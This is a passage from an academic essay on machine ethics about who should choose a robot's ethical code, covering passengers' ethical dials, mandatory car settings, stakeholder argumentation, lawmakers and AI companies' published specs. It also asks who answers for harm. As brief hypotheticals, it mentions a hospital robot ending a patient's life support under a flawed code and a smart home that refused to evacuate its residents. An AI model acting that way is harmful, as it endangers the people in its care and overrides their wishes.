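Ryan Tonkens raised a different problem for Kantian machines in *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009). Kant held that people must never treat a rational, free being merely as a means. A machine that truly followed Kant's ethics would have to be such a being. But engineers would build it to serve other people's purposes and decide in advance how it must behave. By building it, they would be treating it merely as a means, which violates Kant's ethics.

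One reply is that logicist robots are not free agents in Kant's sense. If the programmer is the only agent, as Hooker and Kim assume, a robot can apply Kantian rules without anybody wronging it. This avoids the objection, but the robot then conforms to Kant's rules without being a moral agent itself. The reply also works only as long as robots lack the relevant kind of freedom.

Another reply is that creating somebody with a purpose in mind does not always mean treating them merely as a means. Parents who hope a child will take over the family farm can still respect the child's decision to leave. Engineers could in principle give a machine the same freedom, but it could then reject the code its overseers had chosen. The 2006 method could not allow this, because it aims to guarantee that robots keep to their code.

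Based on Tonkens's argument, overseers could also test a code by asking whether it permits them to install it. A code that fails might still be correct, such as one that forbids all robots in intensive care and therefore forbids its own installation there. A code can also pass without being good, as J does because it contains no rule against installing J.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof shows that equal rights follow from their premises, so anyone who accepts all the premises must accept the conclusion. But an egoist who is more confident that they owe strangers nothing than that premise 6 is true can cite the same proof as a reason to reject premise 6. Both inferences would pass Isabelle's check. A defender of Gewirth has to argue for premise 6 itself to persuade the egoist.

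## Who decides which code the robot gets?

If logic cannot settle which code is correct, some person or institution has to choose one. In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues assigned this choice to "human overseers", helped by ethicists who write specific rules for particular applications. They did not specify who would oversee a hospital robot. The overseers could be the hospital's directors, its doctors, an ethics committee or a health ministry, and these groups may want different things. Directors of a hospital short of money have a reason to prefer J\*, which saves the cost of H2's medication. H2 has a strong reason to reject it, but she has no part in the choice under this method.

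Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, in their section of the 2023 paper by Nallur and colleagues, imagine a company choosing the code. trAIn Inc. wants robots to work in its enormous freight yards. It selects the doctrine of double effect for one yard and installs a formalized version of it in every robot there. When a runaway train is about to smash five robots, another robot flips a switch so that the train destroys only one.

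Nobody works in the yard, and two human overseers watch it remotely by camera. Only machines are at risk, so the company's choice is easy to accept. If people worked there, they could fairly ask why their employer gets to decide when a robot may harm one of them to prevent a greater harm.

Bringsjord's own preference for divine-command theories plays no part in trAIn's choice, but staying out of the choice may become harder. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu worry that unethical machines with more power or intelligence could easily overpower their robots. They would like to build stronger "guardian" AIs to protect humanity, and hope to base them on a minimal selection from the existing theories. Whoever made that selection would be choosing for everyone the guardians protected.

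### Letting the user choose

The debate about who should choose is most developed for self-driving cars, because a car owner's choice could kill a stranger. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose a dial that the passenger sets before a journey. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode everyone counts equally.

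A finer version of the dial gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian:

| Weight of passenger's life | Swerve | Go straight | The car |
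|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.28 | Goes straight |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.035 | Goes straight |

The best argument for the dial is legal. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life can often plead necessity, even if several pedestrians die. A programmer who decides in advance that a car should kill several people to save one is in no danger, and probably could not use that defence. With the dial, the passenger whose life is at stake makes the choice, so the defence may apply again. The passenger might still owe compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

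The dial offers less choice than its name suggests, because its designers have already chosen most of the ethical theory and the user adjusts only one number in it. Suppose the car can stay on course and kill several pedestrians, or swerve and kill one passer-by, and the passenger is safe either way. The setting then has no effect, and Contissa and colleagues have the car minimize deaths. A passenger who thinks it is wrong to steer into a bystander cannot set the dial to follow that belief. Contissa and colleagues reply that the difference between killing and letting die disappears when somebody makes the choice in advance. But a person can also decide in advance never to steer into anyone.

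Even impartiality can mean different things. Suppose going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, and swerving gives each of three passers-by a 60% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the car goes straight and 1.8 if it swerves, so a utilitarian car goes straight. A car that protects whoever faces the greatest individual risk, a rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, swerves. Contissa and colleagues find swerving counterintuitive here, but a user who disagreed would need another dial to choose that rule.

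User choice is easier to defend when the robot mainly affects its user. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, suggests that a robot caring for someone at home could learn how that person weighs privacy against health risks and act on those priorities. She compares the robot to a moral prosthesis, which could help people live by their own standards for longer. Such a robot would suit only people who can still make basic decisions about their lives.

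### One setting for everyone

Most people say they want cars to minimize deaths, but would rather own one that protects them. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* cites research in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. They rated their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them at a median of 19 on a scale up to 100. A car that protected them and their families scored 50.

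Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that this preference leaves everyone worse off. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides about their article, gives an example in which two cars are about to crash, one carrying two people and the other carrying one. The people in one of the cars must die.

If both cars are selfish, the people in whichever car gets to act survive and the others die. If each car is equally likely to act, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If both cars minimize deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats, so their risk of dying is 1/2 with selfish cars and 1/3 with cars that minimize deaths.

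Now suppose that one of the three, Johanna, can choose her own setting. If she alone is selfish, she dies only when she is travelling alone and the other car gets to act, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The same reasoning gives her risk in the remaining case:

| | The others minimize deaths | The others are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimizes deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna is selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

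Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do, and the same is true for each of them. So all three choose it and face a risk of 1/2, although they could have had 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should require one setting for all cars, with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

The calculation relies on everyone being equally likely to travel alone. Someone who always drives alone would die in every such collision with a fuller car under the mandatory rule, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. So the rule is not in that person's interest, though it may still be fair.

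A mandatory setting could also lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in the UK and Japan in which driverless cars attracted fewer potential buyers under every mandated setting than when no setting was specified. Human error is the main cause of about 93% of crashes in the United States, according to Pan's slides. If driverless cars prevented most of these crashes, letting people choose selfish settings might save more lives than a mandate would, at least at first. But the survey asked about hypothetical purchases, and people may worry less about rare dilemmas once such cars are common.

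Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both options. A selfish owner treats strangers merely as a means to survive, while a state that imposes a setting takes a moral decision away from people when lives are at stake. Bracanović would therefore give cars no rule for choosing between lives. But a car that cannot stop in time will still follow some path. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it does what a rule against steering into people would have required, so leaving out the setting has much the same effect as choosing that rule.

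### Giving every party a say

No single party needs to choose the whole code. The Jiminy system, by Liao and colleagues, uses argumentation to settle conflicts between different parties' norms, as in the case of the teenager and the police. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) presents a more developed version.

In the intensive-care unit, H1 could contribute a norm against ending her life support, the hospital could add one about costs, and a third, requiring human authorization, could come from the law. Drawing on all three seems fairer than letting the directors decide alone, since people who would suffer from a bad code could object to it before the robot acts.

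However, somebody must first decide who counts as a party, as with Nallur's proposal to let stakeholders break ties. The five people waiting for organs could supply an argument for ending H1's life support, but the software never processes it if they are left out. The manufacturer's position is also awkward, because it is a party to the dispute and builds the system that settles it.

A defender could reply that the law can protect the interests of absent people. Pedestrians cannot give every passing car their preferences, but traffic law already protects them. Relying on the law helps where laws are clear and fair, but it also gives lawmakers much of the power that the system was supposed to share out.

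### Ethicists and lawmakers

Ethicists know the theories and are good at noticing what they imply. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give ethicists considerable authority by calling it incoherent to describe a machine-learned process as unfair without a definition of fairness that a significant portion of professional ethicists affirm.

Misselhorn points out that philosophers agree no more than the general public about which moral theory is correct. The code a hospital's robot gets would therefore depend on which ethicists the hospital hired.

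Expertise also does not give anyone the right to decide for others. Bracanović imagines a machine that freezes time just before a crash, so that an ethics committee can take as long as it likes to decide who should die. He argues that if the committee does not consult the people involved, it treats them merely as means, however carefully it deliberates.

Ethicists can still draft codes and check them for unwelcome consequences, then leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Germany did something like this for self-driving cars. A government-appointed ethics commission reported in 2017 that nobody may offset human lives against each other, and parliament passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021.

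Misselhorn thinks the law should govern robots that operate in public and affect other people's vital interests. Bracanović objects that a majority can be wrong, and that a vote on abortion or capital punishment does not settle whether either is right. Misselhorn answers that a law can be acceptable without everyone agreeing with it. Most German citizens find their country's rules on abortion and assisted dying morally acceptable, and the rules can change, as they did in 2020 when the Constitutional Court overturned a general prohibition of assisted suicide.

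She also points out that laws on abortion limit what people may choose but leave the choice to them, whereas a robot's code has to determine what the robot does. A driver might save a child instead of an elderly person in an emergency, but a law requiring every car to do the same would look like age discrimination.

This suggests that lawmakers are better placed to exclude codes than to pick one. They could require every hospital code to include an axiom that a human must authorize ending life support, and leave the rest to the hospital. Inspectors could then check for that axiom, which is an advantage of the logicist approach. Misselhorn warns that in other systems, a car can favour its passengers through ordinary technical parameters that the manufacturer keeps secret. But logicist robots have such parameters too, so an inspector who found the doctrine of double effect in trAIn's robots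 would still have to ask what value the company had given to an injured worker.

### Codes written by AI companies

The companies that build the most widely used AI systems already write the ethical codes for them. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, several times in 2025. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both documents rank the company's instructions first, then those of businesses that build products on the model, and then those of users.

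Nobody outside Anthropic can switch off certain rules for its models, such as the ban on serious help with making biological weapons. Customers can change many of the defaults, for example by restricting a model to one subject, and can let their users change some too.

Anthropic, like the Rensselaer group, does not commit to one ethical theory. In its constitution, it asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open questions in science. But the company fixes far more of the resulting conduct than the 2006 method does. A hospital that built a robot on such a model could add a rule that the robot may enter a room at night only with a nurse's agreement. But the hospital could not count on the model to follow J, which a prover applies as soon as somebody adds the symbol.

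A company that trains a language model can hardly avoid deciding its ethical code, since training gives the model some values whether or not anyone writes them down. Publishing the code at least lets outsiders criticize it and compare it with the model's behavior, although models do not always follow a written policy. The main objection is that these companies have commercial interests and were not chosen by the people their models affect. In 2025 OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world how its models should behave, and changed parts of the Model Spec as a result. That gave the public some influence, but OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

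### Can engineers stay out of the choice?

Bringsjord and colleagues leave the choice of ethical theory to others, and there is a good case for doing so. Skill in building theorem provers does not make anyone an authority on mercy killing, and an engineer who installed a favourite theory in every hospital's robots would impose it on patients who reject it.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the technical and moral parts of aligning AI with human values cannot be fully separated, because a method of building AI may suit some moral theories better than others. For example, reinforcement learning maximizes a reward, so it fits theories about maximizing good consequences more easily than theories about rights. The logicist systems support Gabriel's point. SDL excludes moral dilemmas, and the Rensselaer group's definition of admiration brings utilities into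 virtue ethics. The engineers made these choices before any overseer selected a code.

Gabriel thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and install it. They might look for common ground in human rights, ask what people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or combine their views by a method such as voting. Each procedure also needs a defence, because someone who thinks that God's commands settle the matter may see no reason to put them to a vote. But people often accept laws they voted against, so agreeing on a procedure may be easier than agreeing on a theory.

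Josiah Della Foresta rejects neutrality and argues that consequentialism is the most plausible basis for machine ethics. Della Foresta illustrates the theory with self-driving cars and objects to deontology because its duties can conflict. Avoiding such conflicts is an advantage for a machine because they cause problems in SDL.

But a theory that always gives an answer can still give the wrong one. J is the sort of answer a simple consequentialist might give about H1, and many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory. Even a sound argument for consequentialism would not show that a hospital may install it against its patients' wishes. Della Foresta's argument addresses only whether the theory is true, which is a separate question from who may impose it.

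Engineers can therefore reasonably leave the choice of code to others, as long as they do not present their own work as ethically neutral. They could give the overseers both the prover and a list of the assumptions they have already made, such as that duties never conflict.

### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose a hospital chooses the code, a contractor translates it into formulas, and another company supplies the prover. R1 then ends H1's life support, and H1 dies. The proof shows which formulas R1 used, so investigators can trace the mistake. If the hospital chose J, the fault lies mainly with the hospital. If it chose O\* and the contractor left out a "not", the contractor made the fatal error. If the formulas were right but the prover applied an invalid rule, the prover's manufacturer made the fatal error. Nallur and colleagues disagree about much else, but they all hold that people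 must not be able to hand their moral responsibility over to the machines they design.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. Misselhorn explains that this "responsibility gap" arises when nobody programmed a machine to break a norm, nobody could foresee that it would, and nobody could control it once it had started. R1 under J does not meet these conditions, because J explicitly requires the killing.

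The smart home that refused to evacuate its residents comes closer, since its designers did not intend the refusal. But it followed from formulas they had written, and they could have discovered it by running the case. Designers have a harder time pleading ignorance about a prover's conclusions than about the behaviour of a system that has learned from examples. The Rensselaer group's virtue learner falls between the two, because its conduct depends on whom it observes.

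A human who makes the final decision is not always responsible for the outcome. An overseer whom R1 consults at night may know nothing about the patient except what R1 reports. Misselhorn points out that such an overseer may have no rational basis for doubting the machine, and thinks it unfair to hold them fully responsible for pressing a button. She assigns much of the responsibility to the programmers, whose algorithms largely determine what the system does. In a logicist robot, the axioms determine much of what the robot does, so whoever chose them should bear a large share of the responsibility.

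The company that built the prover could also be liable if a hospital installed J\*. Contissa and colleagues argue that if an ethical knob has settings that lead to illegal behaviour, its maker is liable along with the passenger who selects them. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells a prover that can run any code. The company could protect itself by making the prover reject codes that lead to illegal behaviour, but customers could then no longer install whatever code they liked.
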